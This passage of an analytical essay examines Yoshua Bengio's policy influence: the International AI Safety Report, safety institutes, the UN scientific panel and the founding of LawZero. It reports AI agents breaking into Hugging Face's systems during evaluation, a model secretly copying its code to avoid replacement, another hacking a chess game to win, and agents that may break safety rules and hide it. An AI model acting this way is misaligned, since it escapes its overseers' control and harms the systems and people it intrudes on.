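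That judgement looked less secure seven months later. In the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together that summer in a real system. AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People stopped the incident, so it falls short of the 2026 edition's definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. But the three conditions closely match those in the edition, so when the incident happened, the Report had already given governments a way to understand it.

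### Why an assessment might last

The American political scientist Peter Haas (1992) tried to explain how experts gain lasting influence over governments. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, he argued that officials facing a complex technical problem may not know what their country's interests are, so they turn to specialists, whose description of the problem then shapes the policy. For example, a trade ministry might think of AI only as an industry to attract until its scientific adviser explains that AI models can also find security flaws in the country's banks.

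Haas called a network of such specialists an "epistemic community". Its members have recognised expertise and share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. If this is right, the Report may matter less for any one finding than for the network of people who produce it and how they teach officials to think about AI risk.

The Report's contributors share standards of evidence, set out in the 2024 rules, and have developed a common account of how loss of control could happen. Some of their ideas have also spread. In July 2026 the UN Panel's preliminary report described the evidence dilemma in very similar terms, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But this is weak evidence of wider influence, because Bengio co-chairs the UN Panel.

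The contributors do not share a policy goal, and the rules would not let them pursue one through the Report. Haas thought that epistemic communities also propose policies, so the contributors are only partly an epistemic community. That probably helps the Report's standing, since people who would never have signed the pause letter can take part.

Two of them are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. Narayanan has been a senior adviser to all three editions. Kapoor joined the writing group for the first full edition and stayed for the second. He complained in Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* that debate had moved from evidence-based safety towards "speculation and existential risks". But he valued the Report for showing what experts with "wildly different opinions"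 agreed on, and thought that setting out their disagreements was useful too.

Kapoor led the section on models whose weights anyone can download, where he argued for measuring "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. In 2023 a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that a language model could help someone create a biological weapon. Kapoor pointed out that all the information involved was also on Wikipedia.

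The continued involvement of these two men is some of the best evidence that the Report improved the field's standing among researchers. A sceptic might lend his name to one edition out of curiosity or politeness, but he would presumably not return for another unless he thought the work was sound. The Report has not won over every sceptic. LeCun, the best known, is not among the writers or senior advisers of any edition.

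The regular schedule is the other reason to expect the Report's influence to last. Each new edition gives officials a reason to return to the subject and contributors a chance to correct the previous one, whereas an open letter makes news only once. The series has already continued through some changes. A Conservative minister wrote a foreword to the interim report, Labour ministers wrote forewords to both full editions, and two new lead writers took over for the second edition. But Bengio has been chair throughout, so nobody knows whether the Report would be as influential under someone else.

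We cannot tell from Haas's theory how long this influence will last. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research on epistemic communities had looked only at groups of scientists, usually one case at a time. Such studies can show that experts sometimes change policy, but not how often they keep their influence once politicians lose interest.

### Scope, balance and speed

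The most thorough published criticism of the Report came from friendly critics, in a Carnegie paper by Pouget and colleagues. One of them, Kwan Yee Ng, had helped write the interim report, and another, Scott Singer, later joined the team for the second edition. They called the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI, then listed its limitations.

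They objected that the report covered only general-purpose AI, leaving out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect many people. But they also doubted that any single report could be broad, fast and politically acceptable at once. They recommended a wide-ranging UN assessment with close government involvement, and a separate annual report on advanced AI led by independent scientists. Narrowing the 2026 edition fits that advice well, but it leaves readers who care most about bias or the environment dependent on the UN Panel, which had only just been created.

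The complaint about balance appears in the interim report itself. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, thought its tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. The report printed no other dissents. Its conclusion partly addresses his concerns by stating that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and describing possible benefits in medicine and education. But the report's purpose was to examine risks, and no edition offers much help to countries that mainly want to know how to benefit from AI.

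Pouget and colleagues also thought the process gave too few people a say, because most of the countries involved were rich, Britain had set the procedures unilaterally, and the chair had full editorial control. The British government says that Bengio and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed the rules, but there is no real dispute about the chair's power. The 2026 edition shows why that power matters. Its several ways to prevent loss of control include building non-agentic AI, which is the approach of Bengio's own laboratory, LawZero. This is a minor concern, since the approach gets only a few sentences and the contributors' page lists Bengio's affiliation, but a chair with less control over the text would be easier to defend.

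Another weakness is that the report tries to represent every view. All three editions report that some experts think loss of control is implausible, some think it is likely and others fall in between. This is honest, but it gives little help to a minister deciding how much to spend on the problem. For the second edition, Bengio added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to give policymakers a clearer sense of possible outcomes. The scenarios for 2030 range from stagnation to faster progress, so the minister still has a very wide range of outcomes to consider.

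Bengio largely accepts the criticism about speed. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote that no single annual report could keep up with AI's progress, and presented the Key Updates as the remedy. The length of software tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate grew from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% at the start of the year to about 25% by October.

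The Key Updates shorten the delay but don't remove it. The second edition was about two months behind the evidence when it appeared, and the Hugging Face incident happened within months of its publication. Faster publication would leave less time for outside review, and that review is much of the reason to trust the Report over a newspaper or a company's announcement. An annual edition with shorter updates in between seems a sensible compromise.

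It is less clear whether the series will continue. In 2025 the British government confirmed Bengio as chair only for that year, and the extension it disclosed that April was for 12 months. The page for the first edition directs readers to the Report's website for "future reports", so officials at least expected more. But by early December 2026 no announcement of a third edition or a new chair had been widely reported, although an edition on the same schedule would be due within about two months.

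## Whether government support lasted: the summits and the UN panel

Governments created the Report and can let it lapse. When they commissioned it in November 2023, Rishi Sunak was Britain's prime minister and Joe Biden was the American president. Both had left office by the time the first full edition came out in January 2025. If official support for AI safety came only from the alarm of 2023, it should have faded under their successors.

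### From Bletchley Park to Delhi

Britain called the Bletchley Park meeting the AI Safety Summit. It was followed by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. None of the later titles included the word "safety", but safety was still high on the agenda in Seoul, where leaders agreed to form a network of national AI safety institutes.

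*World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that governments and companies at the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits agreed broadly to address AI's risks but avoided binding rules. It describes the Paris summit as a major shift in global policy, with even the European Union, once a strong supporter of regulation, backing away from its strictest proposals.

In Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, said restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". His government had scrapped plans to send staff from its safety institute. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration, apparently for different reasons. Courtney Lang said on a Lawfare podcast that Britain's stated objection was that the declaration lacked critical guidance on the global governance of AI. British ministers may also have wanted to avoid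 a quarrel with Washington.

Ali reports that Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton sceptic who helped write the Report, thought Vance was partly reacting to the idea that making AI safer means shutting it down. If so, the pause letter may have done the field some harm in Washington by giving its opponents an extreme demand to reject. Kapoor already disliked that style of argument, so his reading deserves a little less weight. But he didn't side with Vance, and warned that companies would take greater risks if governments openly disavowed safety.

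The G7, a group of rich democracies, moved in the same direction. Lawfare describes a shift from early enthusiasm for AI to growing concern about safety, then back to messages about prosperity. By the Delhi summit, safety was one subject among several.

However, permanent bodies with staff and budgets are a better measure of lasting support than summits, because each summit's host picks a theme that suits it.

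### New names for the safety institutes

In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, British ministers renamed their AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Observers took this to mean the institute would not address algorithmic bias and freedom of speech. It kept running the Report's secretariat, and in December 2025 it became coordinator of the international network of institutes. The new name probably did not harm work on catastrophic risk and may have helped it, since most governments are willing to pay for security.

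The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and rewrote its mission. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The centre would still evaluate AI systems, but the department also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

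In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's term for all AI. The following month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A day later, Euronews published *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026).

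Bringing the testers closer to the White House suggests that the administration is interested in testing AI. But the centre has had three names in three years, and its staff will find it harder to publish unwelcome results if they answer to political appointees.

The British institute had survived a change of government in Britain, but Washington's change of position also affected it. The Trump administration had threatened the institute's supply of models by asking developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new ones with it before release. The administration reversed that request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph for these events.

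Other countries kept founding institutes. Canada opened one in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years, and France followed in January 2025. Australia announced one in November 2025, with A$29.9 million over four years, nine months after the Paris summit had supposedly ended governments' interest in safety. The budgets are small compared with those of the AI companies, but ministers committed the money when AI safety was out of fashion.

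### The American refusal

In February 2026 the United States declined to back the second edition of the Report. Bengio confirmed this and said American officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. The Commerce Department, which had appeared among the first edition's backers, gave no explanation. Its officials may have disliked the content, or the administration may have been avoiding international commitments of any kind, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before.

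The contrast with 2025 is a little misleading, because the American backing for the first edition came from Biden's government. That edition came out nine days after Donald Trump took office, but its writers had stopped work in early December. Trump's government declined to support the Report at its first real opportunity, rather than withdrawing support it had already given.

The refusal had little practical effect. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to the Expert Advisory Panel, and both Britain and China backed the report. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind's parent are all American companies, so the report has lost the backing of the government that matters most for frontier AI, even if officials there still read it.

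### The UN creates a panel

While the United States was withdrawing, the UN was building a similar but larger body. The idea came from an advisory group convened by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, rather than from Bengio. The group proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in 2024, and governments took up both that September in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly established them by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the Panel.

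Consensus means that no country, the United States included, insisted on a vote. American opposition became much plainer within a month. At a Security Council debate in September, the United States opposed all multilateral initiatives on AI governance, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. That same month, people from the Canadian and Chinese safety institutes took part in an event alongside the General Assembly on "red lines" that AI should not cross, but no American official spoke, Axios (2025) reported.

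More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN Panel. Guterres recommended 40, with no more than two of any nationality. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. Two nominees were from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

The United States nonetheless demanded a recorded vote when the list reached the General Assembly on 12 February 2026. Its delegate called the Panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should stick to its core missions. The Assembly appointed the 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records. Only Paraguay voted with the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the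 other 72 member states did not vote.

Ukraine abstained, although its delegate supported the Panel. The delegate objected to the Russian nominee, citing links to a state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

However, the 117 countries were not all voting for AI safety. A country could vote yes because it feared losing control of AI or missing out on it. Uruguay, speaking for a bloc of developing countries and China, stressed that developing countries should have a fair part in shaping AI governance. China's delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity-building, or helping countries develop and use AI themselves, as a "core issue". Britain's delegate was more concerned with scientific rigour and asked the Panel's members to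 publish their working rules.

On 3 March the panel's members elected Bengio as co-chair alongside Maria Ressa, who works on press freedom and the integrity of information. A British minister had chosen Bengio for his post on the Report, so his election by fellow experts is better evidence of his standing among scientists who did not already agree with him.

The Panel resembles the Report in several ways. Its findings need no approval from the UN, and it may not prescribe policy. It examines AI's opportunities as well as its risks, but not military uses. The Assembly created the Panel as a standing body, whereas the Report has no permanent institution to produce it. The Panel's first members serve until February 2029.

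In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argued that bodies like the Panel need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Governments will ignore an assessment that takes no account of political realities, but scientists cannot produce a credible one under political pressure. He wrote that bodies that fail to balance the two "lose authority and wither". Bengio's Report leans towards credibility, since its chair controls the text. The Panel has a stronger claim to legitimacy, but that also means more governments might try to influence it.

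### What the Panel has published

The Panel produced its first report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. According to the page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Safety is prominent in the report, but its findings cover seven areas, including health and education, the economy, human rights, and child safety. In keeping with its mandate, the Panel left governments to decide how to respond to the warning.

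Governments discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. The Panel's report may have been the first scientific account of AI risk that those governments had formally received.

The first thematic brief from the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published on 21 September, was much narrower and examined that summer's breach of Hugging Face. In the Panel's mild interpretation, people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and safeguards are improving more slowly than capabilities. In its grave interpretation, current training methods may give agents goals that nobody chose, and such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. If that is right, better security will not be enough, because a capable agent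 may understand the safeguards and plan around them.

The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This matters because people on either side of the argument often treat a lack of proof as support for their own view.

The Panel defined loss of control more loosely than the Report's 2026 edition had, so an incident that people eventually stopped could meet the Panel's definition but not the Report's. Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, and it would help if he settled on a single definition before governments start writing one into their rules.

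The speed of the brief is a point in favour of institutions. The Panel, which has a UN mandate, assessed the summer breach by the opening of the General Assembly's main week, and released the text unedited to meet that date. An open letter could have appeared sooner, but it would have had only its signatories' authority.

The second brief, on 22 November, dealt with what China had asked for in February. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel advised that countries don't need frontier models to benefit from AI, since they can adapt openly available models or build smaller systems for particular tasks, and that they could avoid many of AI's risks this way. The advice is sensible, and the brief is also relevant to safety, because models can be less safe in languages their developers neglected. But its subject is far removed from loss of control,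 and the Panel will have to keep dividing its time between the two to keep its supporters.

### The Security Council

Two days after the first brief, on 23 September, Bengio addressed the Security Council alongside Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. He asked for far more than the Panel could recommend. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he proposed that:

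- developers prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy;
- governments license frontier AI, as they do medicines, aviation and nuclear energy;
- developers carry liability insurance;
- developers report all security incidents, using a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism.

He also wanted international agreements to support work on AI that is safe by design. He had told American senators much of this in 2023. The insurance requirement would add a financial incentive, because insurers would presumably charge more to cover a riskier system or refuse to cover it.

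Bengio's audience had changed more than his proposals. In 2023 he had appealed to one country's legislature as a professor. At the UN meeting, he spoke as co-chair of a UN body and described an actual incident to representatives of all the major powers. Altman made an overlapping request for fast and accurate reporting of AI incidents, and Amodei wanted ways for states to evaluate frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

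The United States said no. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the Council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Shang and Tan, 2026). Bengio had not mentioned a pause in his speech, although he had said that the companies could slow down. The United States also rejected any push for international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). It has a veto in the Council, so it could block any binding measure there.

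China's delegate, Fu Cong, sounded more favourable. He called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", warned against pursuing "digital hegemony" and said companies should submit to public regulation. But his main complaint was American dominance. He also asked for more open-source cooperation, which fits poorly with Bengio's licences, because no regulator can recall a model once anyone can download its weights. Russia accepted that people must keep control of AI but wanted each state to decide on its own controls.

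Neither of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, endorsed what Bengio had asked for, though only the United States rejected international rules outright. Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader. The American position predated the September debate. In June, Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, had urged countries to see AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

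### Barbados and the November vote

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The word "safety" had last appeared in a summit's title three years earlier. Before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at that September's General Assembly, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). The summit produced no negotiated outcome, and the organisers had not planned one.

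At the summit, Guterres called on governments to start discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, allAfrica (2026) reported. He wants the framework in place by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Gill stressed that it would only be something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so work on the proposal will soon have to continue without him.

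Some leaders suggested ways to influence AI companies without Washington's help. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that the right to cut off a model in an emergency should be a condition of buying it. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market. By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. A separate call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models had the support of 32 states and the European Commission. The European Union, unlike Barbados, is a large enough market to force such terms on companies.

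The UN's own consensus looked weaker the same week. A General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia wrote the draft, which supported the work of the Panel and the Global Dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026).

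The European Union had welcomed the Panel in February, and its member states more likely objected to Russia's text or sponsorship than turned against the scientists. The difference between February's 117 votes and the later 79 therefore doesn't show that the Panel had lost a third of its support. Still, the vote shows how easily other disputes can affect a UN body. Bengio's Report, which involves fewer governments and no votes, has avoided this problem.

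### A wider circle without Washington

The dates favor the view that government support lasted. The General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026, after the Paris summit had turned away from safety and before the Hugging Face breach brought safety back into the news. Australia founded its institute in the same period. These decisions preceded the renewed alarm of summer 2026, so it can't have caused them, and they came too late to be simply a reaction to the alarm of 2023.

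But much of this support was for something broader and easier than restraining frontier AI. Many governments wanted a voice, technical help or a check on American power, and supporting a panel that may not prescribe policy commits them to nothing. Losing US support matters more than losing one vote among 193 because the US government has direct legal authority over companies that Bengio wants licensed. The dispute over the British institute's access to models showed how much even a willing ally depends on American goodwill.

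American policy is not fixed either. In the autumn of 2026 the administration let companies share models with Britain again, signed a largely self-regulatory agreement with AI executives and sent a senior diplomat to Barbados. These steps suggest that the administration objects more to international authority over American companies than to safety testing. If so, it might accept shared technical standards or incident reporting well before licences.

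On this evidence, governments' willingness to study the danger has lasted and spread, but they have shown little willingness, in 2023 or since, to bind the companies by international agreement. The Report and the Panel were well suited to studying the danger. Bengio deserves only part of the credit for the Panel, because the UN's own advisers proposed it. As co-chair, he brought experience from leading an earlier international assessment and knew how to finish a report on time.

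## The case for an independent laboratory: how LawZero was founded and funded

The Report and the UN Panel can inform governments about how dangerous AI may become, but they may not recommend policies and don't build anything. LawZero, the nonprofit laboratory that Bengio launched in June 2025, is trying to build an AI system safe enough to supervise the systems that worry him. The case for it is that AI companies ignored requests to slow down, so somebody without a profit motive has to show that a safer design works. This argument depends on LawZero's independence, and two governments have now promised most of its funding.

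### The 2023 proposal

Bengio told senators in July 2023 that he wanted a network of laboratories to research defences against rogue AI. He gave the details that September in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an article for the Journal of Democracy (Bengio, 2023). He argued that regulation would have gaps because some countries would have weak rules, companies and armies might skimp on safety to keep up with their rivals, and criminals would ignore the law. He concluded that humanity needed "a Plan B" of defensive AI systems more capable than any rogue one.

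The laboratories would be in several democracies, with an umbrella organisation to coordinate them and perhaps pool their computing power. Each would be an independent nonprofit, though governments would pay for most of the work. Bengio wanted several laboratories so that no single failure would be fatal. If one member country stopped being a democracy, or one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, the others would have systems of similar strength. The laboratories would share results among themselves but keep their defensive methods secret so that attackers could not plan around them.

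Bengio conceded that a company could probably raise money faster. But investors expect growing revenue, and an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses, so a company would be tempted to build the more dangerous kind. With government money, the risk was that ministers might want to use the research to gain military advantage, beat other economies or defeat their political opponents at home. He proposed that several democracies negotiate the funding together and agree to rule out such uses.

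In the article, Bengio also acknowledged a problem with the licences he had requested in July. If governments let only a few laboratories work on the most dangerous systems, whoever controls those laboratories could become far too powerful. He therefore thought the laboratories' mission and governance were crucial.

This proposal shows that Bengio was planning laboratories within months of signing the pause letter. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, a short blog post introducing the article, he said he wanted to help with both his "public voice" and his expertise in machine learning. This complicates the usual account of why he founded LawZero. In Patriquin's version (2026), *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Bengio warned the world, saw the companies carry on regardless, realised that warnings weren't enough and began work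 on the future LawZero in the spring of 2024. The companies' indifference probably made the laboratory more urgent, but he already had the idea.

### From Mila to LawZero

LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit, was incorporated in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), and Bengio announced it on 3 June. The name alludes to Isaac Asimov's "zeroth law", a rule in his fiction that a robot must not harm humanity. Mila incubated the project and remains its operating partner, and LawZero's staff work on the second floor of Mila's headquarters.

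Bengio gave up his post as scientific director of Mila, an established institute, to lead LawZero, a group of about 15 researchers in the same building. He is now Mila's scientific adviser and is still a professor at the Université de Montréal.

At the launch he was LawZero's sole president. He now shares the title with Sam Ramadori, who used to run BrainBox AI, a Montreal company that makes software for managing buildings. Bengio directs the science and Ramadori is executive director. In January 2026 LawZero (2026) announced its board of directors:

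- Maria Eitel, the chair, who founded the Nike Foundation
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, once a judge on California's highest court, who now heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*
- Valérie Pisano, chief executive of Mila
- John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce
- Bengio himself

Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, became the first member of a separate advisory council. Nobody on the board represented a government. The board has a closer tie to Mila, which houses LawZero, because Pisano, one of the directors, runs the institute. She had also helped Bengio revise the 2023 article, so at least one director knew the original plan well.

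By July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff. Ramadori told Patriquin he could see it reaching 100 within a year and well over 300 later.

### Donors, then governments

LawZero began with about US$30 million. Its launch statement (LawZero, 2025) lists the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation among the donors. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were already paying for much of the field in 2022, and the Future of Life Institute had published the pause letter. Bengio's new institution therefore initially relied heavily on people who had supported AI safety before he did.

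Bengio expected the US$30 million to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025), or until around December 2026. In August 2025 the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant for work that LawZero (2025) described as safety benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero did not disclose the size of the grant but said it had raised more than US$35 million in total (Hemmadi, 2025). In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources. LawZero, whose staff had more than doubled since the launch, still needed a much larger funder.

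LawZero found two government backers, Canada and Germany. On 14 February 2026 the two countries signed a declaration on AI that named LawZero's research as a possible area of cooperation. Later that month The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that the Canadian government would back the laboratory, although LawZero could not yet say how much it was asking for. The two governments announced the funding on 16 September at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal.

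LawZero (2026) described the Canadian and German funding as "a commitment of up to" C$300 million. The headline of BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) suggests the money had already arrived, but Fortin (2026) wrote more carefully in *ALL IN 2026* that the governments "will grant" up to that amount. By early December there was no widely reported figure for how much either government had paid. The US$35 million or so from donors is a firmer figure, though even "raised" can include grants that arrive in instalments.

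LawZero plans to spend the public money on a larger research team, an office in Berlin and computing. Two Canadian data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C, will help set up computing infrastructure in Canada, though Fortin says only part of LawZero's computing will be there.

C$300 million, or somewhat over US$200 million, is a large sum for AI safety. It is more than four times what Open Philanthropy gave to the whole field in 2023 and six times the five-year budget of Canada's own AI safety institute, although Germany is paying part of the C$300 million.

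LawZero's funding is tiny compared with that of AI companies such as OpenAI, which was valued at US$852 billion in March 2026. That is about 4,000 times the most that the two governments have promised LawZero. A valuation does not measure yearly spending on computing, but it gives some idea of how much OpenAI can raise to buy more. LawZero expects to spend most of its money on computing, so its immediate plan to attach a guardrail to other developers' models suits its budget better than training a rival to ChatGPT from scratch.

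Canada and Germany named LawZero in February, months before the breach of Hugging Face and the renewed alarm of the summer, which suggests that the governments were not simply reacting to the news. The alarm may have helped to close the deal or made it larger, but it did not start the talks. It is too early to call the funding durable, since the promise is less than three months old and neither country has held an election since it was made.

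### The argument for building

In his blog post *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio called the laboratory a "constructive response" to the race between companies. He compared AI development to driving up a new mountain road in thick fog, with no signs or guardrails, while competition pushes everyone to accelerate. His evidence included experiments in which one AI model, on learning that a new version would replace it, secretly put its code where the new version was going to run. Another model was losing at chess and hacked the computer to win.

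More warnings might not help, because the people running the companies have already heard them and can agree with them while still believing they should continue. Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that he had spoken with leaders across the major laboratories and that many shared his concerns. But he said companies like OpenAI and Anthropic think they must stay at the frontier to do any good, and competition then pushes them to build ever more powerful systems.

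A working system that is both safe and useful would be harder to ignore. Companies could no longer say there was no other way to build advanced AI, and a regulator could demand a safer design without seeming to ban the technology. Bengio's history gives this some support, since ChatGPT persuaded him when Russell's book had not, and other engineers may respond the same way.

It is less obvious that the builder has to be a nonprofit. Bengio's reason in 2023 was that AI that cannot act on its own makes less money, which seems right for a system that only answers questions but fits a guardrail less well. A bank that wants AI agents to handle payments has good reason to pay for something that blocks their worst mistakes, especially now that, as Patriquin reports, major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. If companies can profit from selling guardrails, some will build them without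 Bengio. That weakens the case for a nonprofit but makes it more likely that somebody will use LawZero's work.

The better argument for a nonprofit is that a company might keep a safer way to train AI secret as a commercial advantage, or drop it if it slows a product down. LawZero says its technology should be a global public good. If it keeps to that, developers everywhere could use a successful design, including those that would never buy one from a competitor.

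But a demonstration cannot force companies to adopt the design. They might ignore a safer system that is slower or less capable than their own unless laws, insurers or customers push them towards it. Bengio evidently knows this, because he kept calling for licences and liability insurance after founding the laboratory.

### Independence from governments and customers

LawZero said in its launch statement that it had chosen to be a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures". Fifteen months later, it was planning commercial products and had accepted support that two governments had promised, worth about six times everything it had raised from donors.

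The government money fits part of Bengio's 2023 plan. He wanted laboratories to get most of their money from public funds, provided that more than one democracy was involved, and Canada and Germany meet that condition. An office in Berlin also gives LawZero a base outside Canada. Most of the rest of the plan has not been carried out. There is one laboratory rather than a network, which by Bengio's 2023 reasoning is a single point of failure, and there is no umbrella organisation to stop a funder from using the research for national advantage.

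Both governments have also openly sought some national advantage. The February declaration is part of a programme to build "sovereign" AI and reduce dependence on foreign technology. Canada's AI strategy, published in June, proposes to treat models from developers such as LawZero and the Toronto company Cohere as "strategic assets" that stay "anchored on Canadian soil", The Logic reported. When the funding came through, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said it would help ensure that the next generation of AI was built "on Canadian terms".

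Wanting to depend less on American companies is far from seeking the economic or military dominance that Bengio warned about, but it is still in some tension with the idea of a global public good. Suppose LawZero develops a guardrail that works, and a Canadian minister wants Cohere to have it a year before anyone else. Publishing it immediately would probably be safest for the world, but the minister would represent one of LawZero's two largest funders.

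Bengio told Goldman that even a safe method could do harm "in the wrong hands", and that LawZero's directors would help decide whom to work with, how to share the research and how to stop it becoming "a tool of domination". The directors are well known and have careers of their own, so they should find it easier than most employees to refuse a minister. But that year LawZero also had them oversee its computing strategy and fundraising, which makes them responsible for finding money as well as the ones who would have to turn it down if it came with bad conditions.

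There is no sign so far that the money has made Bengio more cautious in public. A week after the announcement, he asked the Security Council for licensing, compulsory insurance and incident reporting, which a government hoping to promote its own AI industry might not welcome. But neither Canada nor Germany had much reason to object to a speech aimed mainly at American companies. Having to criticise a funder's AI policy would be a harder test.

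LawZero may find pressure from customers harder to resist. Catherine Saine, who runs its operations, told Patriquin that the laboratory might work with companies such as Cohere to build its methods into their models, and might eventually offer a complete model of its own. She also said it saw several ways people might end up using its technology, so the business plan is still vague. Asked about profit, Ramadori said that if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, the staff would still open champagne, because "We've won".

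That is a good answer about motives, and the nonprofit form supports it because LawZero has no shareholders expecting a profit. But a nonprofit with 300 salaries and a large computing bill still needs income. OpenAI also began as a nonprofit, and it created a for-profit arm in 2019 largely because it needed more money for computing. Public funding could protect LawZero from having to do the same, provided that the governments pay and keep paying.

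Selling a guardrail would also create a conflict of interest, because LawZero would depend for income on the companies whose systems it was supposed to restrain, much as auditors depend on fees from the firms they inspect. Every guardrail needs a threshold for how much risk of harm to allow, and a low threshold blocks many harmless actions as well as dangerous ones. A customer whose agents keep stopping unnecessarily will ask for a higher threshold or look for another supplier. LawZero could reduce this problem by publishing its thresholds or letting an outside body set them.

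## Whether LawZero's "Scientist AI" can work in time

LawZero's independence will matter little if its design, Scientist AI, does not work. Scientist AI would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no goals of its own. Bengio and his colleagues have published a detailed mathematical argument that such a system would be safe, but no results from a working version.

### Why Bengio expects hidden goals

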